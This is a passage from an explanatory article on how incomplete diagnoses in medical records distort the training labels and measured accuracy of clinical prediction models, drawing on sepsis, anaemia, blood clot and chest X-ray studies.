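| Model trained on blood results | 49 | 58 | 11 |

For the same number of tests, gradient boosting models, which combine many small decision trees, found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of kidney disease and 29% fewer of anaemia when trained on recorded diagnoses. They were still much better than random testing. With logistic regression, a simpler method, the gap was 22% for diabetes and 21% for anaemia. For kidney disease, the gap was 17%, and it appeared only after the researchers removed hundreds of sparse inputs that logistic regression handled badly.

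One reason for the gap is that a diagnosis changes the care a person receives. Among people with a diabetes-range value, 99% of those who had an HbA1c test in the year before enrolment already had a record of diabetes, compared with 39% of those who hadn't had the test. The researchers removed the codes for these tests from the inputs, but visits and prescriptions remained. A model trained on recorded diagnoses can therefore learn to spot the regular care that diagnosed people receive and undiagnosed people don't, which is a form of label leakage that occurs over years instead of hours.

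The diabetes result is the hardest to interpret. The model trained on blood results chose 74% of the undiagnosed non-white participants for testing and found 89% of the cases among them, while the other model chose 26% and found 32%. Among white participants, the two models found the same share of cases. But HbA1c can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar, so some of the extra cases may not have had diabetes. The anaemia result is better evidence because the gap widened from 29% to 48% when the researchers counted only people with clearly low haemoglobin, below 11 grams per decilitre.

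The researchers also trained models to predict which undiagnosed people would receive a diagnosis within five years. They then scored all the anaemia models in two ways:

| Training label | AUROC for anaemia present at enrolment | AUROC for a diagnosis within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Blood result | 0.710 | 0.634 |
| Blood result or recorded diagnosis | 0.678 | 0.648 |
| Recorded diagnosis | 0.655 | 0.642 |
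| Diagnosis in the next five years | 0.628 | 0.696 |

The model in the last row was the best at predicting later diagnoses and the worst at finding people who had anaemia on the day. A health service that compared the four models on later diagnoses would therefore choose the worst one for case finding. Doctors recorded most cases of diabetes within five years, and for that condition a model trained on later diagnoses found as many cases as one trained on blood results. Later diagnoses are a reasonable label when the delay is short compared with the window, but a poor one when many people never receive a diagnosis.

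#### Limits of the study

A single blood sample can't show that a condition lasted. When UK Biobank measured some participants again a few years later, only 26% of the 452 people with anaemia-range values who still had no diagnosis remained in that range. The figures were 43% for diabetes and 70% for kidney disease, but those groups had only 23 and 61 people. Some of the "missed" cases were therefore mild or temporary, although the gap between the models was wider for clearly low haemoglobin, which suggests that these cases didn't create it. UK Biobank participants are healthier and less deprived than the general population, and the researchers didn't test the models outside UK Biobank.

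All three conditions are common, and an ordinary blood test finds them. The study needed about 175,000 blood samples to find 628 undiagnosed people with reduced kidney function. For a disease that affects 1 person in 100,000, the same number of samples would include about two cases. Nobody has made a comparable measurement for porphyria or the heparin reaction, and the delay could be longer for conditions that doctors seldom test for.

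### How researchers date the onset of sepsis

Sepsis is more common than most of the events discussed so far, and no single test confirms it. But hospitals record the time of every order to the minute, so researchers can compare a model's alerts with the first order suggesting that a doctor suspected sepsis.

Many studies use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and, around the same time, a rise of at least two points on a standard score of organ failure. Databases don't record a doctor's suspicion directly, so researchers infer it from orders for antibiotics and for a culture of blood or another body fluid. *Rare Event Early Detection* (2026) applies a similar rule to 1,570 trauma admissions, 535 of them with sepsis, and sets the onset at the time a clinician ordered the blood culture. A model trained on this dataset learns to predict the clinician's order, and any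 delay between the infection and the order becomes part of the label.

Doctors may also want to treat sepsis before a patient meets the definition. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians would have started them 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

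This is earlier than many models are designed to give a warning. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained to predict onset within the next six hours. Its main evaluation labels the six hours before onset "yes" and all earlier hours "no". If the survey is a good guide, the average clinician would already be treating the patient during the last hour labelled "no". But every case in the survey was sepsis, so it can't show how often the same clinicians would have given antibiotics to patients without it.

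### The Epic sepsis model before and after treatment

Hundreds of American hospitals have used a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells medical record software. The first version calculated a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them, or 4.9%.

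They looked for four signs that a doctor suspected sepsis: an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers took the highest score for each patient and calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time with an earlier cut-off:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
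|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model's positive predictive value is about the same as the base rate, so a flagged patient was no more likely to develop sepsis than anyone else. Cutting off the scores before the first blood culture order alone reduced the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, while cutting them off before the first order for fluids reduced it only to 0.61. Doctors often order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise a patient's score.

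But an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data, which would reduce its accuracy even if it made no use of what doctors did. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues first tested the effect of having less data by dividing the cases into five groups by the number of orders available. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before patients met the criteria, although the gap was smaller in the groups with more data.

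A simpler comparison model used vital signs, nursing scores, age and other basic details, and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before patients met the criteria to 0.51 before treatment, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. Since the simpler model lost 0.09 without using orders, most of the Epic model's drop probably came from having less data and making predictions earlier in the illness. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of what the Epic model gained from doctors' orders. It may be too low, because nurses' scores can also reflect concern about a patient.

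Using each patient's highest score may also have affected the results. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, time for about 15 scores. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, time for more than 250. The highest of 250 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 15, which could help explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5. Using the highest score could also have raised the AUROC for the whole stay, because patients with sepsis stayed in hospital about three times as long as the others. Do and colleagues found the first of these effects in 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. When they compared patients with and without sepsis over similar lengths of time, the results based on highest scores improved.

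### Newer sepsis models

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for scores from before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At Michigan, the AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.47 for the first version in the earlier study.

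The two Michigan results come from different years and use different definitions of sepsis, so the improvement may be smaller than it appears. But Wong and colleagues also ran the first version on the same visits, and the second version did better at every site, both before patients met the sepsis criteria and before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. They suggest that using antibiotics as an input contributed to the first version's poor results. Each hospital also adjusted the second version to its own past data.

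With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new model's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, depending on the site. That could be enough time to act, but only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model was more accurate at sites where most sepsis began in the emergency department, so cases that begin later in a hospital stay seem harder to predict.

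Three features of the study may make the model look better than it is. Its definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so patients whom nobody suspected of having sepsis don't count as cases. The model was already sending alerts during the study, and an alert that prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics can help a patient meet the definition. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the rate of sepsis didn't change and the old model had already been sending alerts. They also left out patients who met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because the model isn't reliable for them. This removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site.

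*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) similarly reports that removing all scores that came after orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUROC under two of three definitions of sepsis, and lowered it slightly under the third. Removing scores that came after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75 under Sepsis-3. The result of such a check depends on which order researchers treat as the first sign of suspicion. A lactate order is a weaker sign than an antibiotic prescription because a doctor may request the test as a precaution. A high score after that order could still persuade the doctor to start treatment sooner.

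Newer models can contain information that doctors haven't yet acted on. But in August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version and 95 were using the second.

### Predicting sepsis in children from the first four hours

Sepsis is rare among children who visit an emergency department. Alpern, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis*, used data from the first four hours of each visit to predict sepsis within 48 hours of arrival. They trained their models on 1,604,422 visits to hospitals in five American health systems and tested them on 719,298 later visits. They excluded children who already had sepsis in the first four hours, which removes much of the error of crediting a model with predicting sepsis that already meets the definition.

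The better of the two models reached an AUROC of 0.94. According to PECARN, the emergency research network behind the study, 0.37% of the children in the test data developed sepsis. At a threshold that caught 90% of them, the model had a specificity of 80.7% and would flag about one visit in five. Doctors would have to evaluate 59 flagged children for each one who went on to develop sepsis, a risk of about 1.7%. That risk might justify rechecking a child's heart rate and blood pressure, but not giving antibiotics to every flagged child.

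The models' inputs leave less room for label leakage than those of the first Epic model. They include vital signs, long-term illnesses, recent emergency visits and the nurse's triage score. Don't Forget the Bubbles' *Using machine learning to predict sepsis in kids*, a review on a website for children's doctors, notes that the models did about equally well without the triage score. The remaining inputs still reflect some clinical judgement. Oxygen level was an important input, for example, and staff who didn't measure it probably saw no sign that the child was struggling to breathe.

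The study shows that the models can identify children at higher risk before they meet the definition of sepsis, but it doesn't show that the models can do this before a doctor becomes concerned. The researchers excluded children who met the definition in the first four hours, but included those whose doctors had already started treating an infection. To find out how many alerts would come before a doctor suspected an infection, they would have to repeat the test with only children who had no order for antibiotics or a culture at the four-hour mark, as Kamran and colleagues did with adults.

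## Measured accuracy: scoring a model against incomplete diagnoses

Model builders usually test a model on patients set aside from the same records that supplied the training data, so the test labels have the same kinds of errors as the training labels. Flagging an undiagnosed case counts as a false alarm, and missing one counts as a correct "no". Scores can therefore be too low or too high, and they can rank a worse model above a better one.

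### Two models with 5,375 alerts each

In the hospital with 100,000 admissions, 500 patients have the event and 200 of them have a recorded diagnosis. Suppose the hospital compares two models that each flag 5,375 patients. Model A finds 80% of both the recorded and the undiagnosed cases. Model B finds 90% of the recorded cases but only 30% of the undiagnosed ones, perhaps because it has learned the signs that lead doctors to order the test.

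| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases flagged (of 200) | 160 | 180 |
| Undiagnosed cases flagged (of 300) | 240 | 90 |
| All cases flagged (of 500) | 400 | 270 |
| Sensitivity measured on the records | 80% | 90% |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 54% |
| Positive predictive value measured on the records | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| True positive predictive value | 7.4% | 5.0% |

The hospital can calculate only the two figures based on its records, and Model B does better on both. But Model A finds 130 more patients with the event. The gap is wider for case finding, where Model A would lead to 240 new diagnoses and Model B to 90.

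Measured sensitivity is correct only if a model finds recorded and undiagnosed cases equally well, as Model A does. Measured positive predictive value equals the true value multiplied by the share of the true cases the model flags that have a recorded diagnosis. That share is 40% for Model A and 67% for Model B, so the measured value understates Model A's true value by more. Specificity hardly changes. For Model A, it is 94.8% when measured against the records and 95.0% in truth, because only 240 true cases among 99,800 patients are wrongly counted as false alarms.

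A larger test set from the same hospital would make these figures more precise, but Model B would still come first. The UK Biobank anaemia models also swapped ranks depending on whether the researchers scored them on later diagnoses or on blood results.

### Scoring only the patients who had the reference test

If researchers leave untested patients out of the test set, as some do with the training set, the measured accuracy can be badly wrong because the tested patients are not typical. This error is called verification bias.

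*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two such problems. In partial verification, only some patients have the reference test. In a study of scans for the spread of oesophageal cancer, for example, surgeons could take tissue samples only from spots that showed up on the scan, because a clear scan gave them nowhere to sample. In differential verification, patients who don't have the reference test have a different, usually weaker one, and the researchers treat the two results as equivalent.

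A study of whether a simple check of arm movement could rule out an elbow fracture shows the effect of differential verification. Patients who failed the check had an X-ray, while those who passed got a phone call 7 to 10 days later. But 181 patients who passed had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these X-rays to estimate the results if every patient had had one, the chance that a patient who passed had no fracture fell below the 97% that the researchers wanted.

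#### The Begg and Greenes correction

The statisticians Begg and Greenes developed an early correction for partial verification. It assumes that, among patients with the same result on the test under study, doctors choose at random whom to send for the reference test. Patients who did not get the reference test would then have the disease as often as those with the same result who did.

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) applies the method to a thallium scan, which uses a radioactive tracer to look for narrowed heart arteries. The reference test is an angiogram, an X-ray taken after a doctor injects dye into the arteries. Of the 2,688 patients scanned, only 471 had an angiogram.

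| Thallium scan | Disease on angiogram | No disease on angiogram | No angiogram | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Among patients who had an angiogram, the scan found 195 of 200 cases, a sensitivity of 97.5%. Its specificity was only 14.4% (39 of 271). But doctors sent 30% of patients with a positive scan for an angiogram and only 3.5% of those with a negative scan, so these figures leave out most of the cases the scan missed.

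The correction takes three steps:

1. Among tested patients with a positive scan, 195 of 427 had the disease, or 45.7%. Applied to all 1,423 patients with a positive scan, this gives about 650 cases.
2. Among tested patients with a negative scan, 5 of 44 had the disease, or 11.4%. Applied to all 1,265 patients with a negative scan, this gives about 144 cases.
3. Corrected sensitivity is 650 / (650 + 144), or 81.9%. The same steps for patients without the disease give a specificity of 59.2%.

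The positive predictive value stays at 45.7% because the method assumes that the tested patients with a positive scan represent everyone with a positive scan. The corrected sensitivity is much less certain than the original figure seemed. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 93% because the estimate of 144 missed cases is based on five patients.

Arifin and Yusof also try a method that lets the decision to test depend on the disease itself, as it might if doctors notice symptoms that the table doesn't include. With this method, estimated sensitivity is 71.2% and specificity is 64.4%, and about 30% of patients with a negative scan have the disease, instead of 11%. The data can't show which result is closer to the truth, because the methods differ in what they assume about the patients who had no angiogram.

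The Begg and Greenes assumption is plausible when doctors order the reference test mainly because of the result under study, but much less plausible for a new warning model whose scores they haven't seen. Suppose doctors in the running example tested 2,000 patients and found the 200 recorded cases. Model A flags 160 of those cases. It also flags 440 of the 1,800 tested patients without the event, because tested patients tend to look ill. Its positive predictive value among tested patients is therefore 27%.

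The correction would apply that 27% to all 5,375 flagged patients, and the 2.9% found among tested patients without a flag (40 of 1,400) to all unflagged patients. This would give an estimate of about 4,100 events in a hospital that has 500, and a sensitivity of 35% for a model whose true sensitivity is 80%. The estimates are wrong because doctors chose whom to test based on what they saw at the bedside, and the model's flag doesn't account for that.

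### How the choice of patients changes each measure

Verification bias doesn't affect all measures of accuracy equally. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, study what they call label selection, which means that only some of the patients on whom a hospital would use a model have a known label. They divide it into three classes:

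- Selection is completely at random if neither the patient's data nor the outcome affects who has a label.
- Selection is at random if it depends only on data that the model also has.
- Selection is not at random if it depends on the outcome itself.

The researchers simulated 10,000 patients, about half of whom had the event, and a model that knew each patient's exact risk. They then hid some of the labels in five ways and scored the model on the patients whose labels remained.

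| Patients with a label | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the true figures) | 0.84 | 75% | 75% |
| A random half | 0.84 | 75% | 75% |
| Mostly hard cases, with a risk near 50% | 0.68 | 63% | 63% |
| Mostly easy cases, with a risk near 0% or 100% | 0.91 | 85% | 85% |
| All non-cases and half of the cases | 0.84 | 75% | 61% |
| All cases and half of the non-cases | 0.84 | 75% | 86% |

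The model was the same in every row, but its AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.91. The ranking measures were wrong when the labels depended on the patients' data, though calibration was still correct. When the labels depended on the outcome, AUROC and sensitivity were correct but calibration was wrong. With half of the cases missing, for instance, the model appeared to overestimate risk even though its predictions were exact.

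AUROC was correct in the last two rows only because the researchers hid cases or non-cases at random. Doctors don't miss cases at random, so real records can combine several of these errors. Corbin and colleagues note that a model may do best on the kinds of patients who usually have labels, since its training data included more of them. Its measured accuracy will then be too high, as Model B's is.

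Weighting can remove the error. A labeled patient who had a 10% chance of being labeled counts ten times, standing in for herself and nine similar patients whose labels are missing. This recovered the true figures in all five scenarios, but the researchers had set the chances themselves. A hospital has to estimate them, and it can't do so reliably if doctors act on information that isn't in the record.

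#### When a useful model appears to get worse

Label selection can also start after a hospital begins to use a model. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on Stanford records to predict the results of common blood tests for sodium, troponin and haematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood). The aim was to advise doctors against ordering a test when its result was easy to predict. They then simulated the models' use on 10,000 tests of each kind from 2020.

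If doctors follow a model's advice to skip predictable tests, those tests disappear from the data and the hard ones remain. In simulated use of models for routine blood tests, the AUROC measured on the remaining tests was up to 20% below its true value. A hospital that saw such a drop might abandon a model that was working as intended. The simulations don't show how large the error would be for clots or seizures.

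The proposed remedy is to withhold a small random share of the alerts. If the computer withholds 5% of them, doctors order those tests as usual, and each result counts 20 times in the calculation. The weighted AUROC matched the true one at every alert threshold the researchers tried. The hospital sets the 5% itself, so no one has to guess why a doctor ordered a test. But the estimate becomes less stable as the withheld share gets smaller.

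### Hospitals that scan more find more clots

The number of clots a hospital records depends partly on how often its doctors look for them, an effect researchers call surveillance bias. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, examined Medicare claims for 954,926 patients who had one of 11 major operations at 2,786 American hospitals. They divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they ordered scans for clots. The lowest group ordered 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000, after adjustment for patients' risks. The highest group ordered 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots.

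Hospitals that scored higher on size and accreditation recorded more clots than lower-scoring hospitals (6.4 per 1,000 compared with 4.8), even though they gave preventive treatment slightly more often (95.5% of patients compared with 93.3%). Hospitals with more high-risk patients would also scan more, and insurance claims may not capture all of that risk. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, repeated the analysis with clinical data and more detailed risk adjustment. Imaging use was again the main driver of a hospital's clot rate, and no other hospital characteristic was significantly associated with it.

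Studies of intensive care patients show the same pattern. The first row below comes from *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* and the second from *Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Cirrhotic Patients*, which compares the study's intensive care unit with two others.

| Patients | Scans only on suspicion | One scheduled scan or weekly scans | Scans twice a week |
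|---|---|---|---|
| Severe brain injury | 5.5% | 15.1% (one scan on day 7) | 20.7% |
| General intensive care | 7.1% | 23.6% (weekly) | 33% |

Differences between the hospitals explain some of this. In the general intensive care studies, for example, every patient scanned weekly received preventive treatment, compared with 61% of those scanned twice a week.

Some of the extra clots found by routine scans would have caused no trouble. *DVT Surveillance Program in the ICU* reports that one unit found 18 leg clots before it began routine scans and 78 afterwards, while the number of lung clots barely changed (22 and 21). Still, 47 of the 78 leg clots needed treatment under the unit's protocol. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19*, a review, compares lung clots by size. Differences in the use of CT scans accounted for 69% of the variation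 between studies in the rate of all lung clots, but only 14% for clots outside the smallest arteries, and the 14% could easily be due to chance. Labels that count only the larger clots may therefore depend less on how often doctors scan, although this comparison rests on 16 studies.

Surveillance bias affects a model's score even if the model and the patients stay the same. Suppose 13.5 of every 1,000 patients in two hospitals have a clot. One hospital records all of them, and the other records only 5.0 per 1,000 patients. A model with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags about 60 patients per 1,000 in each. If the recorded clots are a random sample of all clots, the model's measured positive predictive value is 18% in the first hospital and 7% in the second. A researcher who took the model from the first hospital to the second might conclude that it had failed to transfer.

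### What the scores of clot models mean

A past clot is a strong predictor of a new one, but it also makes doctors more willing to order a scan. *Early Detection of Pulmonary Embolism in a General Patient Population* (Ben Yehuda, Itelman and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that predicts lung clots on admission using only a patient's history. Of 46,639 patients, 4% were diagnosed with a lung clot, compared with 63% (705 of 1,120) in one subgroup of patients who had all had a lung clot before. Some of that increase is real, but to find out how much comes from extra scans, researchers would need to know how many patients without a past clot were scanned.

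The same paper criticises an earlier model that used hospital blood tests, calculating that only 1.8% of its alerts would be right. The sensitivity and specificity quoted in the paper give at most 1.4%. As with Model A's 3.0%, the true share could be higher, because any undiagnosed clots among the flagged patients count as false alarms.

#### An AUROC of 0.94 in intensive care

Guan, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting venous thromboembolism*, used the records of 109,044 patients from 207 American intensive care units. They trained models on data from the first 24 hours to predict a new clot later in the stay. They excluded patients diagnosed with a clot on admission or within the first day. Of the remaining patients, 1,647 (1.5%) had a clot. The preferred model reached an AUROC of 0.94 on hospitals kept out of the training data, with a sensitivity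 of 78% and a positive predictive value of 91%.

The paper defines the outcome as a new clot in a deep vein or the lungs during intensive care. It doesn't list the diagnosis codes or describe a schedule of scans, so the labels probably represent the clots that staff at each hospital happened to look for and record. The rate of 1.5% is far below the 7.1% found in the general intensive care unit where doctors also scanned only on suspicion.

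Incomplete diagnoses affect sensitivity most. The published figures imply that 516 of the 36,302 test patients had a recorded clot, and that the model flagged 442 patients, 402 of them correctly. If the true rate were 7.1%, the test set would contain about 2,580 clots, and 442 alerts could catch at most 17% of them, compared with the reported 78%. The 7.1% comes from one unit with different patients, so this is only an illustration, but the true sensitivity could be far lower than the measured one.

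The positive predictive value is already 91%, so it can't be much too low, but it may be too high. To reach 91% at a base rate of 1.4%, an alert has to multiply the odds of a clot by about 700, compared with 16 for the model in the running example. Guan and colleagues' model uses ordinary inputs such as clotting tests, liver enzymes and past clots. Another intensive care model, which the 2026 sepsis study cites for comparison, reached an AUROC of 0.79. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that patients on ventilators often have lung scans, which may raise the number of diagnoses. This can't explain much of the result, because 42% of patients with clots and 38% of the others were on a ventilator. An independent group would need to repeat the analysis before anyone relied on these figures.

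#### A model for sepsis patients, tested in two hospitals

In *Machine Learning Algorithms to Predict Venous Thromboembolism in Patients With Sepsis*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) developed a model on 25,197 patients from a Boston hospital and tested it on 328 patients at Changshu Hospital in China. They identified clots from billing codes in Boston and from scan reports in Changshu, which routinely scanned the leg veins of sepsis patients who met its high-risk criteria. Clots were recorded in 3.4% of the Boston patients and 9.2% of the Changshu patients. The model's AUROC was 0.956 in Boston and 0.786 in Changshu.

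Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference in scanning was probably a main reason for the higher clot rate in Changshu. They also point out that the patients there were sicker and came from a different population. Problems in the Boston data could also have contributed to the drop in AUROC. None of the 3,521 Boston patients with diabetes had a clot, although about 118 would have had one at the average rate. In Changshu, 5 of 90 patients with diabetes did. If the absence of clots among Boston patients with diabetes is a data error, a model could use it to score well in Boston but not elsewhere.

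The Boston accuracy figures also imply far more clots than the test patients had. The reported sensitivity (88.8%), specificity (94.2%) and accuracy (91.0%) are consistent only if about 59% of the test patients had a clot, but only 3.5% did. At 3.5%, the positive predictive value would be about 36%, not the reported 95.6%. The researchers balanced their training data with artificial cases but say they did not do this to the test data, so the source of the 59% is unclear.

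The Changshu result is more informative because some patients had scans whether or not a doctor suspected a clot. But the hospital scanned only patients it considered high-risk, and its criteria may have shaped the result. All 30 patients with a clot had a catheter in an artery, compared with 18% of the others. Ranking patients by that alone would give an AUROC of about 0.91, compared with the model's 0.786. Severely ill patients are more likely to have catheters and to develop clots. Patients with catheters may also have been more likely to meet the criteria for a scan. If so, the hospital would have found few of the clots in patients without catheters.

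Judging by the subgroup figures, the model found 21 of the 30 clots detected in Changshu, a sensitivity of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 85%. This estimate applies only to clots that the hospital could detect with the scans it did. Leg ultrasound doesn't show clots in the lungs, and patients outside the high-risk group counted as free of clots unless someone had a reason to look.

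## Absent case types: conditions the training data never showed

A case type is a group of cases with a shared cause or presentation, such as hip fractures that barely show on an X-ray. Incomplete diagnosis usually misses some cases of every type. Sometimes it misses every case of one type, and the training data then contains no correctly labelled example of it.

### Four kinds of absence

| Kind of absence | What the training data contain | Example |
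|---|---|---|
| Never present | No patients of this type | Covid-19 before the pandemic |
| Unnamed | The patients, but no label for their condition | An X-ray showing only a goiter, when the label list doesn't include goiters |
| Merged | The patients, under a broader label | Treated and untreated collapsed lungs, all labelled "collapsed lung" |
| Undiagnosed | The patients, labelled "no" | Heparin reactions in patients whose clinical score is too low for an antibody test |

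X-ray collections often include abnormalities that have no label, because someone has to choose the list of labels. CXR-LT 2026, a public competition for models that read chest X-rays, supplied 142,928 training images with labels for 30 categories. As Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, an image whose only abnormality was missing from the list got a zero in all 30. Because "normal" was one of the 30, the labels didn't mark such a patient as healthy. A model that predicts a single event lacks this safeguard, because everyone without a recorded diagnosis of that event gets the same "no".

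The undiagnosed type does the most damage. Larsen and colleagues' study included ten patients who had the heparin reaction but whose clinical scores were too low for the antibody test. In ordinary care, they would be labeled "no", so a model's training data would include this form of the reaction only as negative examples.

### What "no" teaches a model

Suppose a hospital wants a model that detects nonconvulsive seizures. Its doctors order an EEG for every confused patient who has just had a visible seizure, and 30% of those EEGs show further seizures. When a confused patient has kidney failure and no visible seizure, the doctors blame the kidneys and don't order an EEG. Of 1,000 such patients, 50 have nonconvulsive seizures, but all 1,000 get the label "no seizure".

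If a condition is never detected in a group of patients, their recorded risk is 0% whatever their true risk, so a model trained on those records learns 0% even if the true risk is 5%. More data strengthens the error. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating a probability from a few observations is (cases + 1) / (patients + 2). With no recorded cases, the estimate is 8% after ten patients, 0.1% after 1,000 and 0.001% after 100,000.

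The hospital would have had a better chance of finding these patients if it had left them out of the training data. The model would then have had to estimate their risk from other confused patients, some of whom did have seizures. That estimate might have been much too high, but it would not have been forced to zero.

The wrong labels also affect other patients. They make kidney failure look like evidence against seizures, so a model that adds up the effects of its inputs will give a patient with a visible seizure a lower score if they also have kidney failure.

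### Can a model detect what it never saw?

A common argument is that a model can't detect a condition that was missing from its training data. The premises are that training constrains a model's scores only where it has examples, and that patients with the missing condition either have inputs unlike those of any training patient or are mislabeled. If both are true, nothing in training would lead the model to score these patients highly.

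Fitting procedures favour simple patterns, which can extend to kinds of patient absent from the training data. Without that preference, a completely flexible model could match every training label and still give a new kind of patient any score at all. Suppose a model predicts which patients will soon need intensive care, and the base rate is 1%. It has learned from ordinary pneumonia and heart failure that fast breathing multiplies the odds by 4 and low oxygen multiplies them by 5. If a patient has both signs because of a virus absent from the training data, the model multiplies the odds by 20 and gives a risk of about 17%. That figure could be badly wrong, but it is based on patterns learned from other diseases.

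A new disease can look like an old one in the data. When an undiagnosed type resembles a recorded type, labeling its cases as negative does limited harm. If 1,000 patients have identical inputs, and 60 have the recorded type and 40 have the undiagnosed type, the model gives all of them a score of 6% instead of 10%. With an alert threshold of 5%, it still flags both types.

The argument is strongest for a case type that looks different from the known ones and that doctors never test for, like the seizures in patients with kidney failure, but it is weak for a new disease that makes people ill in familiar ways.

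How much a missing condition matters also depends on what the model is meant to detect. A model for general deterioration can flag a patient whose disease was absent from its training data, and that may be enough to bring a doctor to the bedside. Distinguishing the new disease from similar ones requires information about how they differ, which must come from outside the training data.

### Types hidden inside a broad label

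The study that made merged types a well-known problem is now seven years old. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, measured them in three ways:

- **Finer labels.** An expert lists the types in advance and labels each test case with its type. The list can only include types the expert has thought of.
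- **Error review.** An expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This takes less work, but the expert may not notice a rare type.
- **Clustering.** A program groups test cases that the model represents in similar ways, and the researchers look for groups with many errors.

The radiologist on the team found weak spots in three models:

| Broad label | Accuracy for the whole label | Accuracy for the weaker type |
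|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity 98.1% | 90.0% for subtle fractures, 91.1% for fractures through the neck of the thigh bone |
| Abnormal bone or joint X-ray | AUROC 0.91 | 0.76 for worn joints |
| Collapsed lung | AUROC 0.87 | 0.77 for patients without a chest drain |

The researchers report differences of up to 20% on clinically important types, though some of the groups were small. The model missed about four of 38 subtle hip fractures.

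Collapsed lungs are the most worrying case because the model did worst on untreated patients, the ones a hospital would most want to find. The usual treatment is a chest drain, and 80% of the test cases already had one. The model reached an AUROC of 0.94 on those cases, probably in part because a drain is easy to see. This is label leakage, since the drain is there only because a doctor has already found the problem.

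Worn joints are a milder example of the undiagnosed type. A radiologist who checked the labels found that only 60% of the X-rays with worn joints were labeled "abnormal". The model learned from the other 40% that a worn joint is normal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. They don't think the errors on worn joints matter much to patients.

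Clustering helped separate collapsed lung cases with drains from those without. In one group with many errors, 17% of the patients had drains, compared with 84% in a group with few errors. Clustering did not separate the types of bone and joint problems.

More recent work has tried to find, without an expert's labels, the groups on which a model performs poorly. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a system that estimates facts missing from the record, such as the patient's age or the quality of the picture, from the image itself, then checks a model's accuracy in each group. On photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, a model trained with one recent method had an average accuracy of 71.9%, but only 39.1% in its worst group. Retraining with CAPRA's groups raised these figures to 74.5% and 49.4%. With another training method on chest X-rays, though, CAPRA made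 both figures worse.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) grouped chest X-rays by the balance of coarse shapes and fine detail in their signal, a balance that varies with the equipment and processing. A model's AUROC varied up to nearly twice as much across these groups as across random groups of the same sizes.

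These newer groups describe patients and images, not types of disease, so a person still has to work out whether a group on which the model performs poorly contains a distinct form of the condition. All these methods, old and new, also need the broad label to be right. If doctors never diagnose a type, its cases are labeled as non-cases, and a search through the model's missed cases can't find them. They could be found only if the model flags some of them, which would count as false alarms, and someone tests those patients.

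### A liver disease assembled from its visible signs

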